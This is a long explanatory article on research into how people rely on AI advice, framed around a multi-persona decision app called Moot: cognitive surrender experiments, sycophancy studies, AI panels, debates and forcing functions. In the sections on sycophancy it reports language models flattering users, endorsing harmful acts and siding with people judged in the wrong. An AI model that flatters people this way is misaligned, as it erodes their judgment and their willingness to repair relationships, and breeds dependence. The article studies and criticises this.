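Zohny presents ADEPT as a way to explore a disagreement, and warns on the Uehiro Oxford Institute's blog that the "choice of personas drives everything". A Moot user could use the app the same way, swapping one adviser for another and looking for new arguments. The user would still need to check those arguments, since ADEPT's care ethicist supported one of its points with inaccurate citations.

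## What the Wharton experiments on cognitive surrender measured

A bad recommendation from Moot does little harm if the user checks the advisers' arguments before acting on it. The term cognitive surrender reflects a concern that many people do not check. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reported three experiments in which people solved short puzzles with an optional AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set to be wrong about half the time. People who consulted it usually gave its answer, right or wrong.

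### Surrender and its neighbours

In Shaw and Nave's definition of cognitive surrender, an AI's answer, adopted with minimal scrutiny, overrides both intuition and deliberation. They also describe it as a tendency to hand judgment, effort and responsibility to an AI, especially when its answers are fluent, confident and easy to get. They separate it from three related ideas:

| Term | What the person does | Everyday example |
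|---|---|---|
| Cognitive surrender | Thinks about the question briefly, then adopts the AI's answer unchecked | Asking a chatbot whether to repair or replace an old car, and doing what it recommends |
| Cognitive offloading | Hands over a limited task but stays in charge of the reasoning | Splitting a restaurant bill with a calculator, and noticing if the result is absurd |
| Autopilot | Passes the question to the AI without thinking about it at all | Pasting an unread email into a chatbot and sending the reply it produces |
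| Automation bias | Trusts an automated aid over other evidence, or misses a problem because the aid gave no warning | Driving past a "road closed" sign because the satnav shows a route |

The same tool can be used for offloading or surrender. Shaw and Nave mention following Google Maps through unfamiliar streets when they introduce surrender, and later use GPS navigation as an example of offloading. Both can be right, because one driver may watch the road signs while another stops thinking about the route. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave says that people who surrender do not recognise that the AI has made the decision, but the experiments did not test whether participants noticed this.

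Psychologists were studying automation bias, the oldest of these ideas about over-reliance, in the 1990s. Shaw and Nave argue that it concerns specific errors, while cognitive surrender is a broader dependence in which deliberation stops. The two are hard to distinguish in their experiments, because someone who accepts a wrong answer to a puzzle they could have checked has made much the same mistake as a pilot who trusts a faulty instrument over the view from the window.

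### Is AI a third system?

The theory adds a third system to the two popularised by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). Nave illustrates the first two with arithmetic in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026). Most people know at once that two plus two is four, but they have to work out 1,347 times 12. System 3 is reasoning done by an AI, which Shaw and Nave define as external to the brain, automated, based on data and responsive to the user in real time. An AI's answer can support a person's deliberation, prompt more of it by being surprising, or replace it.

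It is debatable whether this makes AI a cognitive system in the same sense as the other two. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that some psychologists doubt human thinking divides neatly into two systems. Chiriatti and colleagues had already proposed a different label, System 0, in 2024. *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (2026) describes a discussion of that proposal, in which participants pointed out that search engines and recommendation systems also take over mental work. They connected this to the older theory of extended cognition, according to which tools outside the brain can form part of a person's thinking.

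A human expert is also outside the brain, and people have always deferred to doctors and lawyers. When The Capitol Forum's interviewer raised the comparison with human advice, Nave replied that AI is always available and takes almost no effort to use. Shaw added that it covers every subject, while an expert covers one. These differences are important, but they concern how easy the advice is to get, and they do not obviously make AI a new kind of cognition. The experiments' results hold either way, but they do not settle the question because no group received the same advice from a person.

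### The puzzles and the first experiment

Shaw and Nave used seven reworded puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which psychologists use to see whether people question their first intuition. Levy (2022), in *What does the CRT measure?*, quotes the best-known example. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, so how much does the ball cost? The right answer is five cents. The intuitive answer, ten cents, would make the bat cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

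The assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, appeared in a chat window with each puzzle. Participants could ignore it or talk to it about anything. If they asked about the puzzle, a hidden instruction made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Participants then typed their own answer.

Study 1 took place in a university laboratory with 359 people. Shaw and Nave randomly assigned 121 of them to work without AI and 238 to have the assistant available.

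| Study 1 | No AI | Assistant set to be right | Assistant set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulted the assistant | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Follow rate, among those who consulted it | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Correct answers, including from people who did not consult it | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

Average confidence was 77.0% in the group with the assistant and 65.3% in the group without it. Participants whose assistant was wrong more often were not significantly less confident. People who said they trusted AI were more likely to follow wrong advice, and those who scored well on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

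The 79.8% follow rate overstates how often the assistant changed an answer. When the assistant was wrong, it gave the answer the puzzle itself suggested. People without AI got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong, so many of those who followed bad advice would probably have made the same mistake alone.

The accuracy figures are a better measure of the harm than the follow rate. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all puzzles. If it affected only the 52.8% of cases in which someone consulted the assistant, it turned a right answer into a wrong one in about 27% of those cases (14.3 / 52.8). That is a large effect, but a third of what the follow rate might suggest.

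### Time pressure, money and feedback

Study 2 tested whether people rely on AI more when they are in a hurry. Of its 485 participants, 228 had 30 seconds for each puzzle and 257 had no time limit. In Study 3, which had 450 participants, 238 earned 20 cents and a chance in a $20 lottery for each correct answer. They also learned immediately whether each answer was right. The other 212 received neither bonuses nor feedback.

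Everyone in these two studies could use the assistant on every puzzle except one, which was randomly placed and served as a comparison. In the table, "AI users" are participants who consulted the assistant on at least two puzzles.

| Condition | Correct without AI, everyone | Correct with right advice, AI users | Correct with wrong advice, AI users | Follow rate for wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
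| Study 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% | 74.6% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% | 72.3% |
| Study 3, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 77.2% | 26.8% | 80.0% |
| Study 3, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 84.8% | 40.6% | 57.7% |

Shaw and Nave expected time pressure to increase reliance on the assistant, but participants with a 30-second limit consulted it slightly less often (49.9% of the time, against 53.9% without a limit). The rate at which they followed wrong advice barely changed. The deadline may have discouraged people from opening the chat, since reading a reply took up some of their time and a missed deadline counted as a wrong answer. When the assistant was right, people who used it under the deadline did much better than people with unlimited time and no AI.

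Bonuses and feedback had a clearer effect. They raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20.0% to 42.3%, and the rate at which they followed right advice from 87.6% to 92.2%. Participants must have become better at telling good advice from bad, because general distrust of the assistant would have made them follow right advice less often too. Shaw and Nave always combined the bonuses with feedback, so how much each contributed is unknown.

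Even so, there is no sign that the bonuses reduced the harm from wrong advice. Across everyone in the bonus group, accuracy was 64.2% without AI and 45.5% when the assistant was set to be wrong, a loss of 18.7 points. In the group without bonuses, the loss was 11.7 points (from 42.4% to 30.7%). The difference between the two losses could be chance, because the figures without AI come from a single puzzle per person. The bonuses made people better at the puzzles with or without AI.

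### The combined results

Shaw and Nave then pooled the three studies and a small additional online sample, for a total of 1,372 people and 9,593 puzzle attempts. They looked at the cases in which someone had consulted the assistant and it was wrong:

- In 73.2% of cases the person gave the assistant's answer, which Shaw and Nave counted as cognitive surrender.
- In 19.7% the person rejected it and answered correctly, which they counted as cognitive offloading.
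- In 7.1% the person rejected it and still got the puzzle wrong.

With bonuses and feedback, the share they counted as surrender fell to 57.9%.

Shaw and Nave also write that correct responding was "over 16 times greater" when the assistant was right. This figure is a ratio of odds from a statistical model, so it does not mean that people got 16 times as many puzzles right. In Study 1, participants got 71.0% of the puzzles right with a correct assistant and 31.5% with a faulty one, a little over twice as many.

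### Correcting the press version

The Next Web reported that participants accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time. That is the follow rate from Study 1, which only covers cases in which people chose to consult the assistant. Participants accepted the wrong answer on about 42% of all the puzzles for which the assistant was set to be wrong (0.528 × 0.798). Shaw included the condition in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, saying that people adopted wrong answers "over 80% of the time" once they had consulted ChatGPT, though the published figure is slightly lower, at 79.8%.

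A figure of 73% is also reported, and *A New Wharton Study on AI Warns of a Growing Problem* (Romero, 2026) gives both. The lower figure comes from the pooled analysis, which includes the participants who received bonuses and feedback.

The Next Web also reported that confidence rose 11.7%. It rose 11.7 percentage points, from 65.3% to 77.0%, a relative increase of about 18%.

According to the same article, Shaw and Nave argue that System 3 may gradually weaken the other two systems through disuse. They did not test this. Each participant took part once, and Shaw and Nave leave the effects of repeated use to future research. They cite a study of doctors whose unaided performance in endoscopy declined after they had used AI. Wharton Executive Education's summary uses the phrase "eroding through disuse" in a passage about workers who routinely defer to AI. Nave told The Capitol Forum that losing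 skills was "a legitimate concern" and would probably happen slowly.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and the knowledge they gained, and interprets this as cognitive surrender. This is only indirect evidence that adults' abilities could weaken through disuse, because failing to learn something is different from losing an ability one already has.

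Shaw and Nave recommend interfaces that encourage people to think when necessary, for example by showing how uncertain an answer is. They also want to keep the time savings, and they suggest letting users choose how much help they get. The Next Web's description of the recommendation, AI that prompts users to think instead of thinking for them, covers only part of this. Nave told The Capitol Forum that policymakers should not interfere with people who knowingly surrender and take responsibility for it. The experiments tested none of the proposed interface features.

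### Objections to the interpretation

Shaw and Nave set the assistant's error rate artificially high to separate people who follow advice from people who reach the same right answer themselves, so the results cannot show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use. Participants benefited from the assistant on average. With right and wrong advice equally common, people with access got about 51% of the puzzles right, compared with 45.8% for people without it. If people kept following advice at the observed rates, the assistant would have to be wrong about 64% of the time before access did more harm than good. The rise in confidence is harder to defend because it was about twice as large as the gain in accuracy.

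The puzzles were also designed to mislead. Levy argues that their wording works as an implicit recommendation, and that people who follow it may be reasonably trusting what others tell them. He cites a multiple-choice version that left out the tempting answer, in which people still got 27% of the questions wrong. This suggests that the puzzles are harder than psychologists often assume, and that intuition does not explain every error.

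In the Wharton experiments, the faulty assistant gave the wrong answer that the question's wording already encouraged. An assistant that priced the ball at 40 cents would probably have fooled fewer people. But a real language model's mistakes can also sound right, so a test with only absurd errors would be too easy.

Deferring to a source that is usually right can be rational, too. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) draws on the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's account of authority, in which it makes sense to defer to someone you can reasonably expect to reach a more accurate answer than you. Many participants could reasonably expect that of the AI, since people without it got fewer than half of the puzzles right, and anyone who had found ChatGPT good at arithmetic had a reason to trust it. Shaw and Nave also write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational".

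The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether participants should have checked. Checking the bat-and-ball answer takes one addition, and in Study 3 people caught more errors when they had a reason to look. But participants in Study 1 got no bonus for a right answer and saw no sign that the assistant was unreliable, so accepting its answer may have been a sensible way to save effort on a task that did not matter.

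The hardest objection to answer is that Shaw and Nave inferred scrutiny, which is central to the definition of cognitive surrender, from people's answers instead of measuring it. Someone who carefully checked the assistant's reasoning and made the same mistake would count as having surrendered. The experiments would also classify a person who ignored a wrong answer and solved the puzzle alone as offloading, even though that person had handed over nothing in the end.

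*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers often measure both well-placed trust and appropriate reliance by how often people agree with an AI. The change in Study 3 makes it likely that many participants had not checked very carefully, but it cannot show which ones.

### AI advice and "I don't know"

A later set of experiments used a different kind of question and always let people say they did not know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Some participants had access to a language model that almost always got these questions wrong.

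In the paid conditions, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table shows how often people declined.

| Experiment | No AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: saved AI answers on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2: unpaid | 17% | 1% |
| 2: paid | 21% | 2% |
| 3: unpaid, no confidence ratings | 32% | 2% |
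| 3: paid, with a reminder at each question | 41% | 8% |
| 4: unpaid, AI answer shown automatically | 35% | 1% |
| 4: paid, AI answer shown automatically | 39% | 7% |

People with AI gave more answers but got fewer right. Without payment, 9.2% of their answers were correct, compared with 27.5% for people without AI. So besides filling gaps in people's knowledge, the AI led some of them to give up answers they would otherwise have got right. In the second experiment, average confidence without payment was 75.9 out of 100 for people with AI and 29.6 for people without it.

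In the third experiment, people who stood to win or lose money consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. People without AI still did much better, at 27%.

This work answers some of the objections to the Wharton experiments. The film questions had no built-in tempting answer, so trick wording cannot explain the results. In the fourth experiment, everyone in the AI groups saw the advice, so the effect does not depend on who chooses to ask for it. The results also differ from those for ordinary advice. In earlier research cited by Marcoccia and colleagues, people typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion.

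They also argue that, because the AI was usually wrong, following it cannot count as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. This argument is only partly convincing. Participants did not know how often the AI was wrong, and their earlier experience with chatbots may have given them good reason to expect a correct answer. People also have less reason to say "I don't know" once they have seen apparent evidence. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the effect is as strong when the AI is usually right.

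### What carries over to Moot

The increase in confidence is the result most likely to apply to Moot. In the Wharton experiments people felt surer when they had an AI to consult, and in the film experiment they felt much surer even though they were usually wrong. Studio 42 promises an end to second-guessing, but a Moot user could leave a session feeling more certain without having made a better choice. This is an inference, since neither team studied personal decisions.

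The follow rates do not transfer in the same way. Shaw and Nave knew when the assistant was wrong because each puzzle had a right answer, which many personal decisions lack. Agreement with the panel would not be evidence of surrender, because many users probably lean towards one option before they open the app. A researcher would have to record that preference first, then see whether the panel vote changed it and whether the user could explain why.

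Participants also risked at most a few cents on each answer, while a Moot user may be risking a salary or a marriage. People would presumably take more care with such a choice, and the paid experiments suggest that even small rewards help. But participants in Study 3 also found out at once whether each answer was right. A Moot user may wait years for such feedback, and will never know how the other option would have gone.

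The Wharton assistant gave one answer and one explanation, with nothing to suggest that another answer was possible, whereas a 3-to-2 vote in Moot shows the user that two personas disagreed with the result. The personas' names and personalities could make the advice more persuasive, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Shaw and Nave did not test whether human-like features cause cognitive surrender. They also did not test the effect of visible disagreement.

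## Whether watching AI advisers disagree makes users think

The best argument for Moot is that it shows users objections. Someone who asks a single chatbot about a quarrel or a job offer may hear little except agreement. In Moot, The Skeptic presumably looks for faults, and a 3-to-2 vote means two advisers disagreed with the majority. If those objections make users reconsider, the app could reduce cognitive surrender instead of encouraging it. That depends on whether ordinary chatbots flatter their users and whether people think harder when AIs disagree. The final vote may also work against this, because it gives users a conclusion they can adopt without weighing any of the arguments.

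### How often chatbots side with the user

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how often language models are sycophantic, meaning that they agree with or flatter the user, when they give personal advice. It tested 11 models on 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, such as adding a former supervisor's signature to a document.

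On average, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than humans did. Cheng and colleagues picked Reddit posts in which the forum's readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, yet the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful acts.

The researchers then ran three experiments on how such replies affect people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict taken from the forum and read one reply. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight turns. Some participants got sycophantic replies and the rest got disapproving ones. The table shows how those who got sycophantic replies differed from the rest.

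| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying how human the reply sounded | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. After a disapproving reply, 75% of the letters contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after a sycophantic reply. Neither a warmer tone nor the label significantly changed people's judgments. Participants rated the sycophantic replies as better and were 13% more likely to say they would come back.

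These results support Cornelia Walther's criticism, in The Next Web, of flattering chatbots. But Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with disapproval and had no neutral group, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap came from the flattery rather than the disapproval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral AI, which presented several perspectives without taking a side. In one of their studies, with 1,099 people, participants who had a single conversation with a sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more than those who talked to the neutral AI, and were no less likely to consider that person's perspective. The two teams measured different things, so both findings can be right. Together they suggest that part of the effect in *Science* came from the disapproving AI changing people's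 minds. That would help Moot's case, since it would mean that an AI's objections can influence people.

### Anat Perry and the claim of decline over time

The Next Web mistakenly reported that Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, co-authored the Science paper on sycophantic AI. Its six authors are Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee, Pranav Khadpe, Sunny Yu, Dyllan Han and Dan Jurafsky, and Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes Perry as not involved in the study. She wrote *In defense of social friction* (2026), a two-page commentary that Science published on the same day as the paper.

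The Next Web also wrote that the paper found users' capacity for independent evaluation "degrades over time". Cheng and colleagues could not have found this, because each person took part in only one session. Cheng said in a Stanford University article (2026) that she worried people would lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations, but the experiments did not test the effects of long-term use.

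Ibrahim and colleagues did follow people over time. They assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI, for three weeks. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The results differed from The Next Web's description:

- Intellectual humility, meaning willingness to accept that one might be wrong, was almost identical after sycophantic and neutral AI.
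- Participants' certainty about their views stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks.
- Participants with the sycophantic AI felt increasingly understood by it. They became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family.
- They were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent no less time with other people.

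None of the trial's four main outcomes measured how well people judged a situation, and three weeks may be too short for a change in their judgment to appear. The evidence so far suggests that flattery can distort a judgment in a single conversation and make people more inclined to go back to the AI. A gradual loss of judgment is possible, but neither study found one.

### Whether five personas can escape the problem

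All of Moot's personas receive the same account, usually from someone with an interest in the outcome. The Reddit data suggest that they can still object. The forum's readers also had only the poster's version of events, and they still concluded that the poster was in the wrong. A one-sided story often contains enough detail for an attentive reader to notice what is missing.

A developer can also set up a single language model to take a critical role. The three AIs in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial all ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and participants recognised the differences between them. To get neutral replies, the researchers had to add a second step that removed validating language. For the challenging version, they inserted a hidden exchange in which a user asks the model to point out contradictions and flaws in reasoning. Naming a persona The Skeptic might therefore not be enough to make it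 critical.

The bigger risk is that the advisers challenge the user's plan but accept the user's account of events. Suppose someone writes that a manager humiliated them in a meeting, and asks whether to resign or complain. The General might recommend a formal complaint and The Diplomat a quiet exit. They would disagree, but neither would have asked what the manager was trying to say or whether a colleague saw the meeting the same way. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective. An adviser assigned to speak for the absent person would address this directly, but judging by their names, none of the five seems to have that role.

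A divided panel can also flatter people by giving each option a defender, so that a user who wants approval can get it from at least one adviser. That approval might be more persuasive than a single chatbot's, because five advisers and a vote look more impartial than one friendly chatbot. Participants in the Science experiments often called sycophantic replies "objective" or "fair", and the replies had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective. It is unknown whether Moot's users react this way.

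It is also unclear how much disagreement people want. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of AI and pick one to continue with, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to. The results of *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) look more encouraging for Moot. The researchers measured the values of 121 people and showed them three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. One adviser appealed to the participant's own priorities but recommended the opposite of what those priorities seemed to favour. When deciding whom to ask, participants chose that adviser 40% of the time, more often than either of the others.

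But the other two advisers recommended the option that better matched the participant's values, and together they received the remaining 60%. The popular dissenter also argued from values the participant already held. A Moot user might therefore welcome an objection from an adviser who shares their priorities but ignore the same objection from one who doesn't.

### What people do when a panel splits

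*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports the experiment most like Moot's vote. In the main study, 260 people in Japan each made 50 predictions with advice from one, three or five AIs. Depending on their group, they predicted whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again. For each prediction, participants gave their own answer and their confidence in it, read each AI's prediction and explanation, then answered again. Each AI was right 70% of the time.

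People with three AI advisers made more accurate predictions than people with one in the income and dating tasks. In the income task, people with three advisers got 73.7% of the predictions right, and people with one got 70.6%. The difference was not significant in the reoffending task. Five advisers were not significantly better than one in any of the tasks.

How the five advisers split had a much larger effect. The table covers cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the majority's. Each pair of figures shows how often participants switched to the majority's answer, first when the majority was right and then when it was wrong. The last column gives the average change in confidence, on a scale from 0 to 6, across all cases.

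| Split | Income | Reoffending | Dating | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 99% / 80% | 68% / 42% | 63% / 56% | up by 0.34 to 0.49 |
| 4 to 1 | 80% / 49% | 35% / 50% | 43% / 38% | little change |
| 3 to 2 | 31% / 32% | 22% / 16% | 24% / 33% | down by 0.14 to 0.62 |

A unanimous panel was very persuasive, even when it was wrong. In the income task, people who had started with the right answer gave it up 80% of the time when all five AIs contradicted them. A single dissenter made people more careful, and their accuracy still improved in all three tasks. But when the panel split 3 to 2, people mostly kept their first answer and their accuracy did not change significantly. They were about as likely to switch to a wrong majority as to a right one, so the close split did not make them better at judging when to follow the panel.

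One reviewer wrote that Moot's votes always came out 3 to 2. If that is true, and if users react as Tsuchiya and Baba's participants did, most would keep the opinion they started with but be a little less confident in it. That would protect them from surrendering to the panel, but it would be the opposite of the rise in confidence at Wharton and of the end to second-guessing that Studio 42 promises.

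The groups with five AIs had only 27 to 32 people each, so the individual percentages are rough. The results also may not apply to Moot. The advisers in the study were simple statistical models that gave separate predictions and did not debate. The researchers chose models that disagreed on individual cases, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations. A close split among the models indicated a hard case, while a close vote in Moot may result from the app's design.

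Moot's named characters may matter less than one might expect. Another 88 people saw three advisers with faces, names and a conversational style. These participants did not differ significantly from people with plain AI advisers in accuracy or reliance on the advice, although one complained that an adviser called William "felt a bit pushy".

### Reading both sides of an argument

Tsuchiya and Baba's advisers never responded to one another. Two other projects had AIs argue, and both found that people did better after reading a debate than after hearing from one AI that defended a single answer.

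In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about scientific and technological developments that few would know well, such as supersonic aircraft policy in the 1970s. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, participants could question a single AI that argued for one of the statements, and their accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%.

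Guessing between two options would be right 50% of the time, so readers of the debates did only modestly better than chance. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, but that gain, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant. People who were less confident at the start benefited more, which is a good sign for an app aimed at people who feel stuck.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar experiment on claims about COVID-19:

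| Participants' earlier views | After a debate | After one AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% to 71.1% correct | 63.4% to 55.9% correct |
| Sceptical | 62.0% to 69.0% correct | 59.3% to 64.3% correct |

The advantage of debate was significant only for people with mainstream views. Among them, the single adviser was also about twice as likely as debate to raise the confidence of people who were wrong and stayed wrong (20.0% against 9.9%).

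These are the best results for Moot's basic idea, but the comparison favours debate because the single adviser in these studies had to defend one answer, which was sometimes false. An ordinary chatbot can present both sides if asked, as the neutral AI in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial did. Users might therefore get part of Moot's benefit for free by typing "give me the best case for each option". However, Yao's tests suggest that such a general request may produce a narrower range of opinions than personas do.

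### Reading is different from weighing

A person can read every argument in a debate and accept the result without weighing the arguments, which means deciding whether each one is true and how much it matters. On factual questions, a rise in accuracy is evidence that people did some weighing, because blindly following either side would not have helped. Decisions such as whether to leave a job usually can't be checked this way.

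Giving people more to read does not reliably make them weigh advice more carefully. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested the effect of showing people additional written analysis from a language model while they predicted incomes and reoffending. It reports no significant change in accuracy or in how often people followed wrong advice, whether the analysis appeared all at once or in stages.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), richer displays of AI advice mostly made people agree with the AI more. For each percentage point increase in how often people followed correct advice, they overrode wrong advice about 0.9 points less often. This still helped on average because the AI was right three times out of four, but people did not get better at spotting its mistakes.

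A change of mind is also weak evidence that a user has weighed the arguments. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) found that counterarguments from a language model substantially changed older people's judgments about moral dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley. One explanation it discusses is that people accept an AI's answer as good enough if they check it and find no obvious errors. A Moot user could do the same, agreeing with each adviser in turn and ending up siding with whichever spoke last or won the vote.

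Disagreement seems to work better when people have to respond to it. According to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), devil's advocates, who are assigned to challenge a group's preferred option, often argue unconvincingly for views they do not hold, and an AI can take over the role. In an earlier experiment it describes, an AI devil's advocate led teams to examine information more carefully and improved their decisions under the right conditions. Those teams had to discuss the objection and agree on an answer, whereas a person using Moot alone can read The Skeptic's objection without responding to it.

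In *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) propose AI panels as a remedy for this kind of passivity. In their design, the AIs present a structured disagreement and the user settles it. They warn against "pseudo-debates" among similar models and against systems that merge the agents' views into a single conclusion. Moot displays a debate, as they propose, but departs from their design by holding a vote. Their paper offers a theory and a research plan, so it is not yet known whether their version would work better. They also point out that confusion can look like careful thought from the outside, a problem illustrated by Tsuchiya and Baba's close votes.

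### Making people examine advice before they accept it

To get users to weigh advice, some designs require them to complete a step before they can accept it, such as committing to their own answer or explaining why the AI might be wrong. This step is called a cognitive forcing function. The idea comes from medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, may have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. Nothing in Studio 42's description of Moot suggests such a step between the question and the vote.

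*Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which interventions that encouraged deliberation reduced overreliance (accepting an AI's output when it is wrong), but users rated them worse. That is a commercial problem as well as a design problem for a subscription app.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared several forcing functions in an online experiment, which they ran in July and August 2025. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or summarising a news article. For each task, an AI produced a plan and a draft, and in three of the five the plan contained a deliberate mistake that carried over into the draft. Participants rated how ready the work was, went through their group's forcing function, rated it again and wrote feedback. There were four groups:

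- 45 people had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan.
- 50 people had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed.
- 59 people did both.
- 60 people simply clicked "Proceed".

People who looked for assumptions changed their rating most often, significantly more than those who only clicked "Proceed". They also accepted faulty work least often, while those who considered "what if" accepted it most often. That difference was significant but modest (Cramér's V of 0.19, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Doing both exercises did not help significantly more.

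Ghosh and colleagues conclude that looking for assumptions was the most effective way to reduce overreliance, but neither exercise differed significantly from clicking "Proceed" in how often people accepted faulty work. A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, estimated that looking for assumptions lowered the odds of accurate feedback to 0.45 times those of the "Proceed" group. If that group had been accurate 60% of the time, people who looked for assumptions would have been accurate about 40% of the time.

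Average ratings of mental effort, time pressure and frustration did not differ significantly among the four groups. But people found the "what if" exercise more helpful, even though those who did it accepted faulty work at the highest rate. A developer who relied on customer ratings could therefore choose the less effective exercise.

### How similar tools end a session

Moot has several close relatives, and the most important difference among them is what the user receives at the end.

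| Tool | What the user gets at the end | What is left for the user to do |
|---|---|---|
| Moot and Deepvote | A vote | Accept or reject the result |
| Delib.io | A single verdict that combines the discussion | Accept or reject the verdict |
| agora | A list of the points in dispute, left unresolved | Decide which points matter most |
| The Council, a Pratt student project | Questions and no ruling | Answer the questions and decide |

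A vote at least shows that some advisers disagreed. A combined verdict may be easier to read, but it can hide how close the argument was. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that developers could reduce confusion by having AIs debate first and then showing a summary of the pros and cons. The agora design comes close to such a summary. Tsuchiya and Baba add that too much filtering could deprive users of the contrasting views they came for.

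*Is That Clear?* cites research that gives some indirect support to the Council, which shares its name with Moot's panel. In that research, people became better at spotting flawed claims when questions prompted them to reason about a language model's answer. Questions about people's own values are different, because there may be no flawed claim to find. Some users may also want an answer after a long day of going back and forth, and would give up on a tool that only asked more questions.

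### One decision in two designs

In an invented example, a teacher in Leeds has an offer from a school in Bristol. The new job pays £4,000 a year more, but a similar flat costs £4,200 a year more. The teacher's father lives nearby and depends on the teacher's weekly visits. The advisers make the same arguments in both designs. The General warns that the offer may not come again, The Architect sees better chances of promotion and The Sage thinks a change is overdue. The Skeptic points out that the extra rent would exceed the pay rise, and The Diplomat raises the father's visits.

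| Stage | Design with a vote | Design that asks for the user's choice first |
|---|---|---|
| Before the advice | The teacher types the question. | The teacher types the question and then writes: "Stay, 60% sure, because of Dad. I'd go if my brother could do the visits." |
| The advice | Five arguments | The same five arguments |
| After the advice | The panel recommends moving, by 3 to 2. | The teacher picks an argument and names something it takes for granted. |
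| The end | The teacher accepts or rejects the result. | The teacher chooses again, with a new level of certainty and a reason for any change. |

In the first design, the teacher learns that three advisers favour moving. If the teacher was already leaning towards staying, the close vote may only add some doubt. If the teacher had no clear view, they could follow the majority without deciding whether a promotion is worth more than the visits.

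In the second, the teacher might notice that The General's argument depends on the Bristol school rarely hiring, which they might be able to check on the school's website. The first note also depends on whether the brother could take over the visits. Nobody has checked this, so the most useful result of the session may be a phone call to ask him. If the teacher later changes their mind, the two written answers will show what changed and why.

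The second design takes longer, and a first answer may be harder to give up once it is written down. Tsuchiya and Baba note that people generally give too much weight to their own estimates and too little to advice. If the teacher's first instinct were bad, writing it down could lead the teacher to keep it despite good objections.

Researchers have tested some of the differences between these designs, though mostly on questions with right answers:

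| Feature | Evidence | Would it help with a decision like this? |
|---|---|---|
| Showing dissent instead of a unanimous panel | Tested on predictions: people followed the majority less, and one dissenter worked better than two | Plausible |
| Arguments from both sides instead of from one advocate | Tested on factual claims: accuracy improved for many readers | Plausible |
| Looking for assumptions | Tested on writing tasks: mixed results | Uncertain |
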